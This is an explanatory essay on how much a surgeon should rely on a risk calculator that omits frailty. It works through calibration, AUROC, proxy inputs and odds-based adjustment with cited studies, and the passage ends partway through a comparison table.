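# How far to trust a decision tool that lacks important information: lessons from clinical judgement

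## What a risk tool knows and what it means to trust it

A clinical risk calculator uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death after surgery. Doctors use these estimates to choose treatments, plan care after an operation and tell patients what to expect. Every calculator works from a limited list of facts, and its user can often observe something relevant that is not on the list. The same is true of newer systems based on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the evidence on what to do in this situation comes from medicine, because medical researchers have compared tools with clinicians for decades.

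Suppose a 78-year-old needs emergency bowel surgery. The surgeon enters the patient's details into a calculator, which returns a 4% risk of death within 30 days. The surgeon can also see that the patient is frail, meaning they have little physical reserve for recovering from illness or surgery, but the calculator has no field for frailty. Should the surgeon still treat 4% as this patient's risk?

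A tool's inputs are the facts it uses for the case at hand. A missing factor is something relevant to the outcome or the decision that is not among the inputs. If the decision-maker can observe a missing factor, as the surgeon can here, it is private information.

### Where the 4% comes from

Developers build a risk calculator from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. The American College of Surgeons based its calculator on more than 5 million operations at 874 hospitals between 2016 and 2020 (*About the ACS Risk Calculator*). A clinician enters the planned procedure and up to 20 facts about the patient, and the calculator estimates outcomes within 30 days, including death. The National Emergency Laparotomy Audit (2025), which follows emergency bowel operations in England and Wales, has a more specialised score with 13 inputs, which do not include frailty.

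A common way to build such a tool is logistic regression. The model gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here the x's are the inputs, the b's are the weights, and b₀ is a constant that sets the baseline risk. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded deaths and survivals most probable. The past data need not include anyone exactly like the new patient, because the model combines separate estimates for each input.

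If Y stands for death within 30 days and X for the inputs, the output is an estimate of P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, describe this as the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values. So the surgeon's 4% is an average over a group. That average blends two risks, in proportion to how common frailty is among people with these inputs:

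P(Y|X) = P(frail|X) × P(Y|X, frail) + P(not frail|X) × P(Y|X, not frail)

Suppose that 1,000 patients share the 78-year-old's inputs and that 40 of them die. The estimate of 4% is then right for the group. Suppose also that 400 of the patients are frail, of whom 28 die, and 600 are fit, of whom 12 die. The risk is then 7% for the frail patients and 2% for the fit ones, so the 4% estimate is too low for the frail patients and twice the correct figure for the fit ones. These numbers are invented, but the share of frail patients is close to the 35.9% that the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit found among patients aged 65 or over who had been assessed for frailty. Finding the real risk for a frail patient with given inputs requires a separate calculation.

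The 7% is also a group average. Some of those 400 frail patients have worse infections than others, and a surgeon who could see that would divide them again. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One person belongs to many groups, and each group has its own rate. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) asks how likely a man called Sam is to die in the next 12 months. We can look up the death rate among people who match Sam on age, sex, smoking and so on, but the answer depends on which variables we choose, and we may have to ignore something relevant about him. Adding variables does not clearly lead to a stable answer, and it shrinks the matching group until only Sam is left.

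*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) points out that valid methods using different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks. Nobody can resolve this disagreement by measuring the patient's own probability because, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains, data can only reveal the average rate in a sufficiently large group. The surgeon therefore has no "true" individual risk against which to check the 4%. The surgeon can ask, however, whether a narrower group, frail people with these inputs, matches the patient better, and whether there are enough data on that group to estimate its rate.

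*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. Different prediction methods can be accurate on different sets of cases, so one should choose a method expected to be accurate on the sets one cares about. This is sensible advice for someone choosing between tools, but it is less help to a surgeon who cares about frail patients and has only a calculator with no field for frailty.

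### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is one of two measures of performance that developers usually report. It is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a tool predicts a 4% risk of death for each of 1,000 patients and about 40 of them die, it is well calibrated at that level of risk. If 80 die, it has underestimated the risk by half.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels of strictness for this test. The loosest compares only the average prediction with the overall event rate. The strictest, which they call utopian, requires the predicted risk to match the observed rate for every possible combination of predictor values. Even a tool that met this standard could be wrong about frail patients, because the standard covers only combinations of the tool's own inputs.

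Dawid shows why with the example of a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster there who always announces a 50% chance of rain is well calibrated, but anyone who checks only the odd-numbered days will find that it rained on all of them or on none. Dawid's strongest test is whether forecasts hold up within every subset of cases that one can pick out using the forecaster's own information. The test uses only that information to be fair to the forecaster. The calculator may meet that standard, because the surgeon is picking out a subset with information that the calculator never had.

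Calibration also has to be kept up to date. The National Emergency Laparotomy Audit's *NELA Risk Adjustment Model* explains that in October 2020 the audit updated the weights in its earlier calculator but kept the same inputs, partly because national mortality after these operations had fallen since the original data were collected.

The other common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures ranking. It is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. Suppose two patients die, with estimates of 12% and 4%, and three survive, with estimates of 2%, 3% and 6%. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived, and in five of them the patient who died had the higher estimate, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.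 Doubling all five predicted risks would not change the AUROC, because their order would stay the same.

A tool can therefore rank patients well and still mislead anyone who acts on its percentages. Van Calster and colleagues describe two cardiovascular risk models tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would qualify for treatment under QRISK2 and 206 under Framingham.

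### Frailty and the Clinical Frailty Scale

Frailty becomes more common with age but is not the same as age. *Am I ever going to get back to being how I was*, a study of older people's experience of emergency bowel surgery, describes frailty as a syndrome of declining physical and cognitive health that ranges from robustness to severe vulnerability. Clinicians often rate it on the Clinical Frailty Scale (CFS), from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). A score of 4 means vulnerable, and most studies count a patient as frail from 5 (mildly frail).

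The rating rests on clinical assessment and needs no equipment, which suits an emergency. But Park, Alani and colleagues (2024), in *Frailty using the Clinical Frailty Scale*, note that acute illness can distort an impression formed at the end of the bed, and that a long illness before surgery may have changed the patient's usual state. Some evidence suggests that ratings vary between clinicians, although a large study in intensive care found good agreement.

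Frail patients do worse. Park and colleagues pooled studies of emergency bowel surgery and found that the odds of death within 30 days (deaths divided by survivors) were 3.84 times as high for frail patients as for others. An earlier report by the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit gives figures for patients aged 65 to 79, the 78-year-old's age group. Among those who were not frail, 4.0% of patients who saw a geriatrician died in hospital, compared with 5.5% of those who did not. Among frail patients, the figures were 9.7% and 15.8%.

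Adding the whole of that difference to the calculator's 4% would be a mistake, because frail patients also tend to be sicker in ways that calculators already record. Some inputs are proxies that partly stand in for a missing factor. The American College of Surgeons' calculator, for instance, has included functional status, according to *Self-reported mobility as a preoperative risk assessment tool in older surgical patients*. *Comparison of the clinical frailty score (CFS)* (Palaniappan, Soiza and colleagues, 2022) shows how large the overlap can be. In its Scottish data, the odds of death for the frailest patients were 15.7 times those of the fittest. After the researchers allowed for age, sex, general physical health and antibiotic treatment, the ratio fell to 3.62.

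They also found that adding the CFS to the audit's risk score did not raise its AUROC, which was already 0.84. Park and colleagues cite a study at a single British centre where adding it did raise the AUROC among older patients, from 0.814 to 0.864. But how well a score ranks all patients is a weak test of whether its estimates are right for frail ones, who made up only about a tenth of the Scottish patients with a frailty rating. A tool could underestimate the risk for most frail patients with little effect on its AUROC.

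### Trust in the tool and reliance on its output

Trust in a tool is a general judgement that its outputs are good enough to use across many cases. Evidence on calibration and AUROC supports or undermines that judgement. Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the output, which may differ from how far they say they trust the tool. A surgeon can fully trust a calculator and still rely less on its output for one patient.

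Barreñada and colleagues show that models that perform well overall can give very different risk estimates for the same patient. They estimated the risk of cancer for 100 patients with ovarian tumours, using 59,400 models built from the same six candidate predictors. The models differed in statistical method, the definitions of the measurements, the hospital whose patients supplied the data and the random sample used for training. With 10,000 training patients per model, the average AUROC was an excellent 0.93, yet the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 39 percentage points on average. With surgery recommended at a risk threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of the models gave a different recommendation from the majority for a given patient.

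They still want such models to "inform, not dictate" care. A model can improve decisions across a population even if its estimate for any one patient is shaky. They measured the spread with the choice of predictors held fixed, so a missing factor is a further source of error. It is also easier to deal with, because uncertainty about how best to build the model could push the 4% either way, whereas frailty gives the surgeon a reason to think it is too low.

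The audit's guidance separates trust in its risk score from reliance on it. It recommends the score as an important step in recognising high-risk patients, but it also tells hospitals to class patients with a CFS of 5 or more as high-risk whatever their predicted risk. A predicted risk of 4% would otherwise fall in the low-risk band, which ends at 5% in the Royal College of Surgeons' categories that Palaniappan and colleagues used. The label matters because the audit expects high-risk patients to go straight to critical care after surgery. But the rule doesn't provide a new percentage, which the surgeon may need when discussing with the patient whether to operate.

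When a tool's inputs leave out something relevant, the surgeon has to decide how much that should change their reliance on a particular output. Always following the output has some advantages, since formulas have a strong record against unaided clinical judgement and a fixed policy protects patients from a doctor's passing hunches. But it also requires the surgeon to treat the patient as a random member of the group with the same inputs, even though the surgeon can see which part of the group the patient belongs to. In the invented example, the tool understates the risk for all 400 frail patients. Its overestimates for the 600 fit patients cancel out these errors on average, but that doesn't help the frail patients.

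The other familiar answer is to use one's judgement. The notice on the American College of Surgeons' *ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* comes close to this, warning that factors outside the estimate may increase or decrease the risk and advising patients to consult their doctor. The warning is true, but it does not identify the factors or indicate how much they matter. Two surgeons who both notice that a patient is frail could estimate the risk at 6% and 30%, and both would have used their judgement. A surgeon might also raise the estimate because the patient is old and in poor general health, even though the calculator has already included both factors.

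## Finding out what the tool has not seen

Checking a tool's inputs keeps the surgeon from counting age or poor health twice, and from leaving the estimate at 4% in the mistaken belief that the calculator covers something it lacks. The surgeon lists the inputs, lists what a competent person would want to know before deciding about this patient, and marks whatever the tool lacks. For each gap, the surgeon checks whether one of the inputs already serves as a proxy for the missing information.

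### Comparing the two lists

The comparison is easiest when developers publish their inputs. *Development and Evaluation of the Universal ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Bilimoria, Liu and colleagues, 2013) lists all 21 inputs to the American College of Surgeons' calculator. They include the procedure, age group, sex, body mass index, functional status, smoking, whether the case is an emergency, and illnesses such as diabetes, heart failure, sepsis and widespread cancer. They also include ASA class, the American Society of Anesthesiologists' rating of a patient's overall physical health, but not frailty.

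The developers chose inputs that predicted outcomes, that surgeons would routinely know before operating and that made clinical sense. An important fact can therefore be absent because it is hard to obtain in time. According to the American College of Surgeons' *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions*, some omitted facts overlap with existing inputs, and others, such as laboratory results, may not be available when surgeon and patient discuss consent. The inputs in 2013 included a previous cardiac event, but the standard inputs listed in *Enhancing the American College of Surgeons NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Hornor, Ma and colleagues, 2019) do not. Because the list can change, users should check the fields of the version they are using.

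The other list should start from the patient and the decision. I.M. Matters' *Factor frailty into preop assessment* (2018) reports the advice of a physician at the Billings Clinic in Montana, who recommends assessing frailty, baseline cognition, risk of delirium, functional status, nutrition, and the patient's goals and expectations. For the 78-year-old who needs bowel surgery, part of the comparison might look like this:

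| What the surgeon wants to know | Nearest input in the 2013 list | What the input leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How severe the infection is | Sepsis, in four levels | Differences within a level |
| Frailty | Functional status, ASA class, age group | Frailty in someone who still manages daily tasks |
| Memory and thinking | None | Dementia and milder problems |
| Nutrition | Body mass index class | Recent loss of weight or muscle |
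| Help at home | None | Who can help, and with what |
| What the patient wants | None | All of it |

### Four kinds of gap

The model never included frailty, so the surgeon cannot enter it, however carefully they have assessed it. Measurement time does not explain the omission, since eFrailty's *Risk Analysis Index*, a frailty questionnaire, takes three minutes. *Prevalence and outcomes of frailty in emergency laparotomy* cites a 2021 guideline from the UK's Centre for Perioperative Care that recommends a frailty assessment for all patients aged 65 or over. The surgeon may well already have a frailty score in the notes.

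Other facts have a field, but nobody fills it in. Suppose the 78-year-old arrives confused and without records, and no one knows whether they have heart failure. The American College of Surgeons tells users who do not know an answer to leave the field at its default, which is usually "No". The calculator then returns the same percentage as for a patient whose doctors had ruled out heart failure. If nobody can find the answer in time, the surgeon can run the calculator once with "No" and once with "Yes" to see how much the answer changes the percentage.

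Tools handle missing inputs differently. PREDICT v3, which estimates survival in early breast cancer, gives no estimate if a mandatory input is missing. This is inconvenient, but it shows the user that there is a gap. In *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, PREDICT v3 could not give an estimate for about a quarter of the patients in one dataset. The machine-learning models in the same study did produce estimates for these patients, although the best single model performed worse for them.

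A missing entry can also be informative. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* describes a planned model that will treat a missing entry for a condition such as diabetes as a sign that the patient does not have it. For some tests, the model will use whether a result exists as an input, because a doctor's decision to order a test may reflect the patient's health.

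A field can also record a fact too coarsely. Functional status, which reflects how much help a patient needs with everyday activities, has only three levels (independent, partially dependent and totally dependent). A mildly frail person who still washes and dresses alone can count as independent, as would a marathon runner of the same age. Hornor and colleagues had this problem when they used the same levels to measure functional decline after surgery. Patients who were already partially dependent seemed somewhat protected against decline, probably because their decline was recorded only if they became totally dependent, which is a large step. The study also counted cognitive impairment only if a doctor or nurse had documented dementia or something similar, so it missed early problems.

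Some facts are hard to record. A surgeon may notice that a patient looks grey and exhausted, or struggles to follow a conversation they could have followed last week. Support at home is nearly as hard to record. Hornor's team sorted patients into "home alone", "home with support" and "not from home", but "home with support" could mean living with a daughter who is a nurse or with a husband who is frail himself.

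The right response depends on the kind of gap. A phone call to the family doctor may fill a blank field. If a field is coarse, the surgeon can ask where in the category the patient falls. If a factor was never in the model, the surgeon needs outside evidence on how much it matters. Colleagues will learn how a patient looks only if someone describes it to them.

### Whether another input covers the gap

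When developers fit a model without frailty, the weights on proxies such as age, functional status and ASA class absorb part of frailty's effect.

Hornor and colleagues studied 38,048 patients aged 65 or over at 21 hospitals and predicted four outcomes, first with the calculator's standard inputs and then with six more: living situation, falls in the past year, use of a mobility aid, cognitive impairment, consent signed by someone else, and palliative care on admission. With the standard inputs, the odds of delirium after surgery were 3.15 times as high for patients aged 85 or over as for those aged 65 to 74. With the extra inputs, the ratio fell to 2.29. The odds ratio between the highest and lowest ASA classes fell from 3.49 to 2.68. Part of the association of age and ASA class with delirium had reflected facts missing from the standard inputs, such as cognitive impairment and falls.

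The extra inputs improved the ranking of patients only slightly. The AUROC rose from 0.841 to 0.857 for delirium and from 0.823 to 0.833 for functional decline. The researchers concluded that the standard inputs already contained much of the information in the new ones. Even so, with all the other inputs in the model, the odds of delirium were 2.57 times as high for patients with cognitive impairment as for those without. Death was not among the four outcomes, so we cannot tell from these results how much of frailty's effect the surgeon's 4% already includes.

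Proxies sometimes make up almost completely for missing information. The American College of Surgeons' general calculator has no field for the reason a patient needs bowel surgery, such as a tumour or a perforation. Bilimoria and colleagues compared it on 88,334 patients with an earlier calculator for colon operations that did include the reason, and found that the specialised calculator performed only slightly better. The College explains that inputs such as the procedure code and emergency status may account for most of the risk associated with the reason for surgery.

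The proxies for frailty are weaker. *Can the frailty score independently predict postoperative morbidity* reports that a frailty scale still predicted complications and death after major bowel cancer surgery when the researchers adjusted for ASA class, tumour stage and surgical approach. *Assessing and managing frailty in emergency laparotomy* cites a study of 980 patients aged 75 or over who had cancer surgery, in which frailty predicted death within six months but ASA class did not.

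The size of the gap also varies between tools. *Frailty and outcomes in heart failure patients* tested the MAGGIC score, which estimates the risk of death in heart failure. Adding a frailty score raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.71, whereas in the Scottish data on emergency bowel surgery, adding frailty did not raise the AUROC at all. Evidence that one tool's inputs cover frailty well is therefore a poor guide to whether another tool's inputs do.

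ASA class is a further complication because it is itself a clinician's judgement. *Comprehensive Peri-Operative Risk Assessment and Management of Geriatric Patients* describes it as subjective and highly variable between raters. One anaesthetist might put a frail patient in a higher class because of the frailty, while another might consider only diagnosed diseases. The surgeon can ask whoever assigned the class what they took into account.

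After checking the proxies, the surgeon only has to judge whether the patient is frailer than the entered facts suggest. If the 78-year-old is partially dependent and has a high ASA class, frailty is to be expected, and the 4% probably reflects some of it. If the form describes an independent patient with few illnesses but the surgeon sees someone who can barely cross the room, the calculator has missed much more. The College similarly reserves its manual adjustment for significant risk factors that the entered facts do not already capture.

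### Facts that change the risk and facts that change the decision

Some missing facts should not change the estimate. The 78-year-old may fear life in a nursing home more than death. That fear does not change the patient's chance of dying within 30 days of surgery, so the surgeon should keep the estimate at 4%, but it may be a good reason to choose a different treatment.

The same distinction arises with a left ventricular assist device (LVAD), an implanted pump for people with advanced heart failure. In *A multi-site study of clinician perspectives* (2025), by Dexter, Kostick-Quenet and Blumenthal-Barby, a cardiologist calls the implant "such a personal decision" because patients must weigh a longer life expectancy against quality of life and possible complications. Two patients with the same survival estimate could reasonably choose differently.

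There are exceptions. A patient who refuses a ventilator or critical care after surgery changes the treatment they will receive, and so their risk. Frailty can matter in both ways, since it raises the chance of death and the chance of losing independence, which some patients care about more.

Patients' preferences are easy to overlook because hospitals often fail to record them. Hornor and colleagues had a field for evidence of advance care planning, in which patients set out their wishes for future treatment, but dropped it from their models because the data were missing for more than 83% of patients.

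The surgeon should also check that the tool predicts something the patient cares about. The College's calculator stops at 30 days because the College collects data on complications only for that period. But it became more useful to patients who fear dependence in August 2019, when it began showing surgeons estimates of outcomes such as delirium and functional decline for patients aged 65 or over (Medical Xpress, *ACS NSQIP surgical risk calculator predicts outcomes for geriatric surgical patients*, 2019). In Hornor's analysis of functional decline, 37.7% of patients had lost some independence by the time they left hospital.

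*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar mismatch in child protection. Hotline workers must decide whether a child is at risk and needs a visit, but the tools they use predict whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. A family may need help even if removal is very unlikely, so a low score would be a bad reason to close the case even when the prediction is accurate.

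### What users know about the inputs

The comparison assumes that users can find out what the tool's inputs are. Since 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a tool that draws on hundreds of facts in administrative records to score reports of child maltreatment from 1 to 20. Researchers spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors there. Most knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used, even after years of daily use. The county had published documentation online, but told staff little about the tool because it worried they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

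The staff taught themselves instead. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, and they ran it with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They learned a lot this way, including that repeated reports about a family raise the score. But some believed that adding people always raised it, when more children lowered it. One screener said that the allegations had no effect, then saw the score rise after new allegations were entered. The county had added broad categories of allegation to the model in 2018. Someone who thinks the allegation doesn't affect the score may add its full weight to a score that already includes part of it.

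The same staff were often good at noticing facts that the tool lacked. In one case the score seemed high mainly because of a father's records, but the call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low because the tool had no information about a visiting relative who might have posed a danger. The staff did not follow the score in either case. Knowing their cases well helped them, even though they had only a rough idea of the tool's inputs.

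Sometimes even a determined user cannot get the full list of a tool's inputs. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, studied a tool whose several hundred possible inputs were public. A statistical procedure selected a subset for the model, and the designers and the county agreed to keep that subset secret. Users could rule out anything that was not on the public list, but they could not be sure whether the tool used a given item on it.

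Saxena (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, reports that child-welfare caseworkers did not realise that two systems they used every day were algorithmic. One of them, an assessment called CANS, considers a child's behaviour, risks and needs over the last 30 days. A consultant objected that a child could be doing fine now even though staff knew that a traumatic trigger was coming.

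Doctors who used the HeartMate 3 Risk Score, which estimates one- and two-year survival with and without an LVAD, were in a better position. Dexter and colleagues conducted 76 interviews with 34 cardiologists and nurse coordinators between 2020 and 2024. One doctor said the factors in the score were "well known" to the clinicians treating these patients. Even so, the researchers thought many early doubts about the score rested on assumption rather than experience. One doctor pointed out that no calculator could account for an injury to the heart during the operation. But the doctor could not have foreseen such an injury either, so it is not private information.

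Most of the doctors came to accept the score after seeing a validation study, hearing respected colleagues endorse it and using it for several months. These are good reasons to trust a tool in general, but they do not show what it lacks for a particular patient. *Current issues of destination therapy in Japan* points out that the trial behind the score excluded people with certain abnormal blood results, including those that indicate poor kidney function. A doctor could fill in every field for such a patient and get an estimate based on no similar patients. Anyone who checks a tool's inputs should also check which people its developers left out of the data.

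### AI systems that use health records

Listing the inputs is harder when an AI system draws on a large part of a patient's record. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studied a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The on-screen recommendation referred to the outcomes of 100 patients similar in "presentation, current status, and overall disease severity". A doctor could not tell from this whether the system had any information on frailty. The study's supplement lists the kinds of input: demographics, existing illnesses, charted observations, medications and earlier decisions about managing the patient's circulation. This list is still ambiguous, because a charted observation could be a blood pressure reading or a nurse's note on mobility.

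Clinicians may assume that a decision tool covers whatever they consider important. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, clinicians routinely took patients' social circumstances into account and expected AI systems to do the same. By contrast, *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models*, a review of research on emergency neurological care, found that clinicians had reservations about the limited selection of variables in the models. Clinicians with either view would still have to check whether a particular tool includes a particular fact.

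Health records also contain traces of what doctors think. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) discusses models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, across about 42.9 million hospitalisations. The models came close to the published performance of models that had the full record, even without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and asks for closer monitoring, and a model can learn that such activity often precedes a bad outcome.

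A doctor's suspicion may therefore become an input to the tool within a day. Until someone acts on the suspicion, the tool has no data about it, and the doctor has a reason to think the estimate is too low. Once the orders are in the record, the estimate may already reflect the suspicion, and a doctor who adjusts it upward could count the same worry twice. With a tool of this kind, the doctor needs to ask both what they have noticed and whether the record already shows that they acted on it.

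## Working out how far to move the estimate

Once the surgeon has established that the calculator lacks frailty, and that its other inputs cover frailty only in part, they can work out how far to move the 4%. For this they need the conditional likelihood ratio, which is how much commoner frailty is among patients who die than among patients who survive, when all of them have the same inputs. The rule is:

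new odds = tool's odds × conditional likelihood ratio

In odds (deaths divided by survivors), a risk of 4% is 0.04/0.96, or 1 to 24.

### The odds calculation

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which links the probability of death given frailty to the probability of frailty given death. As before, Y is death within 30 days and X is the set of inputs. With F for frailty, the theorem gives one equation for death and one for survival:

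P(Y|X, F) = P(F|X, Y) × P(Y|X) / P(F|X)

P(not Y|X, F) = P(F|X, not Y) × P(not Y|X) / P(F|X)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(F|X), which is the same in both. The left side becomes the odds of death for a frail patient with these inputs. The right side becomes the tool's odds multiplied by P(F|X, Y) / P(F|X, not Y), the conditional likelihood ratio.

Suppose that, among patients with the same inputs as the 78-year-old, half of those who die are frail and 24% of those who survive are frail. These figures are illustrative, and they assume fewer frail patients than the earlier example. The ratio is 0.50/0.24, or about 2.1. Multiplying odds of 1 to 24 by 2.1 gives odds of 0.087, and converting back to a probability (0.087/1.087) gives about 8%. For a patient who is not frail, the surgeon compares the shares who are not frail, which are 50% of those who die and 76% of those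 who survive. That ratio is 0.66, and the risk is about 2.7%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. In a group of 2,500 people with these inputs, the figures would be:

| | Died | Survived | Total | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 50 | 576 | 626 | 8.0% |
| Not frail | 50 | 1,824 | 1,874 | 2.7% |
| All | 100 | 2,400 | 2,500 | 4.0% |

If the hospital sends patients to critical care when their risk reaches 5%, none of the 2,500 would go based on the calculator's estimate of 4%. After the adjustment, only the frail patients reach the threshold.

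The surgeon has to multiply odds because multiplying percentages breaks down at higher risks. A patient with a 60% risk would end up at 125%, whereas multiplying the odds gives 76%. How much the same ratio adds depends on the starting risk. It raises a 1% risk to about 2%, and a 20% risk to 34%, so "frailty doubles the risk" is a fair summary only for low-risk patients.

Multiplying the odds by 2.1 is similar to adding an input to the logistic regression model. The model's weighted sum is the natural logarithm of the odds, so the multiplication adds about 0.7 to it. A developer who added frailty to the model would also refit the other weights. The surgeon can't do that, so the ratio has to allow for what age and functional status already contribute to the estimate.

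### Patients who turn out not to be frail

The two adjusted risks average to the calculator's 4%, so raising the estimate for frail patients means lowering it for everyone else. A surgeon who moves frail patients up to 8% and leaves everyone else at 4% will predict 125 deaths when there are 100. This mistake is easy to make because frailty is more noticeable than its absence.

If nobody has assessed the patient for frailty, the estimate should stay at 4%, which is the right average for someone who may or may not be frail. A surgeon who is unsure can take a weighted average of the two results. If, given everything the surgeon knows, there is a 70% chance that the patient was frail before this illness, the risk is 0.7 × 8.0% + 0.3 × 2.7%, or about 6.4%.

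Dividing patients into frail and not frail works poorly near the cut-off. Suppose the 78-year-old scores 4 on the CFS, just below the usual cut-off. The calculation would treat this patient as "not frail" and lower the estimate to 2.7%, which is probably the wrong direction. In the Scottish audit that Palaniappan and colleagues analysed, 17.1% of patients with a score of 4 died within 30 days, compared with 15.6% of those with a score of 5 and 2.1% of those with a score of 1.

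The same gradient appears in longer follow-up. In *Estimating the effect of frailty on long term survival following emergency laparotomy*, Price, Pearce and colleagues followed 23,290 patients who were still alive 90 days after surgery. After adjustment for other characteristics, the rate of later death was 1.86 times as high with a frailty score of 4 as with a score of 1 to 3, 2.23 times as high with a score of 5, and 5.80 times as high with a score of 8. A separate ratio for each score would therefore be more useful to the surgeon than a single ratio for frailty, if the studies were large enough to provide one.

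### Double counting

A study that simply compares frail patients with everyone else gives only a crude likelihood ratio. Suppose half of the patients who died in such a study were frail, compared with an eighth of the survivors. The ratio is then 0.50/0.125, or 4. Multiplying the calculator's odds of 1 to 24 by 4 gives odds of 1 to 6, a risk of about 14%.

That answer is 6 percentage points too high. Part of the crude ratio reflects age, ASA class and functional status, which the calculator already included in its 4% estimate. The surgeon who multiplies by 4 counts these factors twice. People often fail to allow for this kind of overlap.

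Counting the deaths shows the error. If the 626 frail patients in the table had a 14% risk each, 89 of them would die. The whole group has only 100 deaths, so only 11 of the other 1,874 patients would die, a risk of 0.6%. A surgeon who finds 0.6% implausibly low should also doubt the 14%.

Missing factors can overlap with one another as well as with the inputs. Suppose the surgeon has already raised the estimate to 8% for frailty, and poor nutrition, taken alone, has a conditional ratio of 1.5. Frail patients are often badly nourished, so among frail patients with the same inputs, the ratio for poor nutrition might be only 1.1. The estimate should then rise to 8.7%, rather than the 11.5% that a ratio of 1.5 would give. Each new ratio has to hold among people who share the inputs and every factor the surgeon has already used, which is why adjusting for a long list of factors tends to go wrong.

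### What the frailty studies support

Published studies seldom report the conditional likelihood ratio. They usually report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of death for frail patients with the odds for fit ones. The calculator's 4% is an average over frail and fit patients, so multiplying its odds by an odds ratio moves the estimate too far, even if the researchers adjusted for everything in the tool.

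An odds ratio can be much larger than the likelihood ratio for the same patients. For the frailest Scottish patients (a score of 6 or 7), the crude odds ratio was 15.7. In the counts from Palaniappan and colleagues, these patients made up about 15.6% of those who died and 4.3% of those who survived, which gives a crude likelihood ratio of 3.6. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 24 by 15.7 would give a risk of 40%, whereas multiplying them by 3.6 gives 13%. Even the 13% counts age and illness twice.

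A surgeon or researcher can convert an odds ratio (OR) into a likelihood ratio (LR) if they know b, the share of survivors who are frail:

LR = OR / (1 + b × (OR − 1))

In the illustrative case, the odds ratio between frail and fit patients is 3.17 and b is 0.24. The formula correctly gives 2.1. For the surgeon's purpose, both the odds ratio and b should come from patients with the same inputs.

Park and colleagues pooled 12 articles covering 5,704 patients and reported a main odds ratio of 3.84. They calculated it from raw counts of deaths, so it doesn't show how much of the difference a risk tool already accounts for. Only two of the studies they found had added the CFS to an existing tool for emergency bowel surgery, and those two had conflicting results.

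One of them, by Isand and colleagues in 2023, is the single-centre British study in which the CFS improved the national audit's tool for older patients. It covered 793 patients, 411 of them aged 65 or over. Across all ages, the tool's improvement was not statistically significant. Among the older patients, the CFS also raised the AUROC of P-POSSUM, an earlier surgical score, from 0.775 to 0.846. The other study is the Scottish one, which found no gain.

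The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The Scottish patients were of all ages, and few were frail. Isand's positive result was for patients aged 65 or over, 59% of whom counted as frail or vulnerable (a score of 4 or more). A factor that matters mostly in older patients will improve the ranking of those patients more than the ranking of all ages together. The Scottish records also had large gaps. Of 2,246 patients, 1,434 had a CFS score and 1,080 had a score from the audit's tool, so the test of the two together used less than half the sample. Isand's study is also limited, because it was retrospective and came from one hospital group.

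Isand's team also adjusted for age and for the risk that the audit's tool had predicted, which gives a result closer to what the surgeon needs. Compared with patients who scored 1 to 3, the odds of death within 30 days were 5.0 times as high with a score of 5, 13.5 times with a score of 6 and 34.5 times with a score of 7. These ratios compare patients to whom the tool had given similar risks, so they leave out most of the double counting. But they are very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.3 to 96.6 for a score of 7.

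Other studies found much lower figures. Palaniappan and colleagues found an adjusted odds ratio of 2.54 for a score of 5 compared with a score of 1, with an interval from 0.81 to 7.96. Hajibandeh and colleagues, in a British study of 1,043 patients that Park and colleagues also reviewed, found an adjusted odds ratio of 1.10. Their model included muscle loss measured on CT scans, which predicted death better than the CFS did. Muscle loss is a large part of frailty, so a frailty rating may add little to a model that already includes it.

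The next table applies these odds ratios to the 4%, still assuming for illustration that 24% of survivors with the same inputs are frail. The comparison is rough because the studies adjusted for different variables and used different reference groups.

| Source of the odds ratio | Odds ratio | Risk if multiplied directly | Risk after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajibandeh and colleagues, model with muscle loss | 1.10 | 4.4% | 4.3% |
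| Palaniappan and colleagues, score of 5 | 2.54 | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Isand and colleagues, score of 5 | 5.0 | 17.2% | 9.6% |

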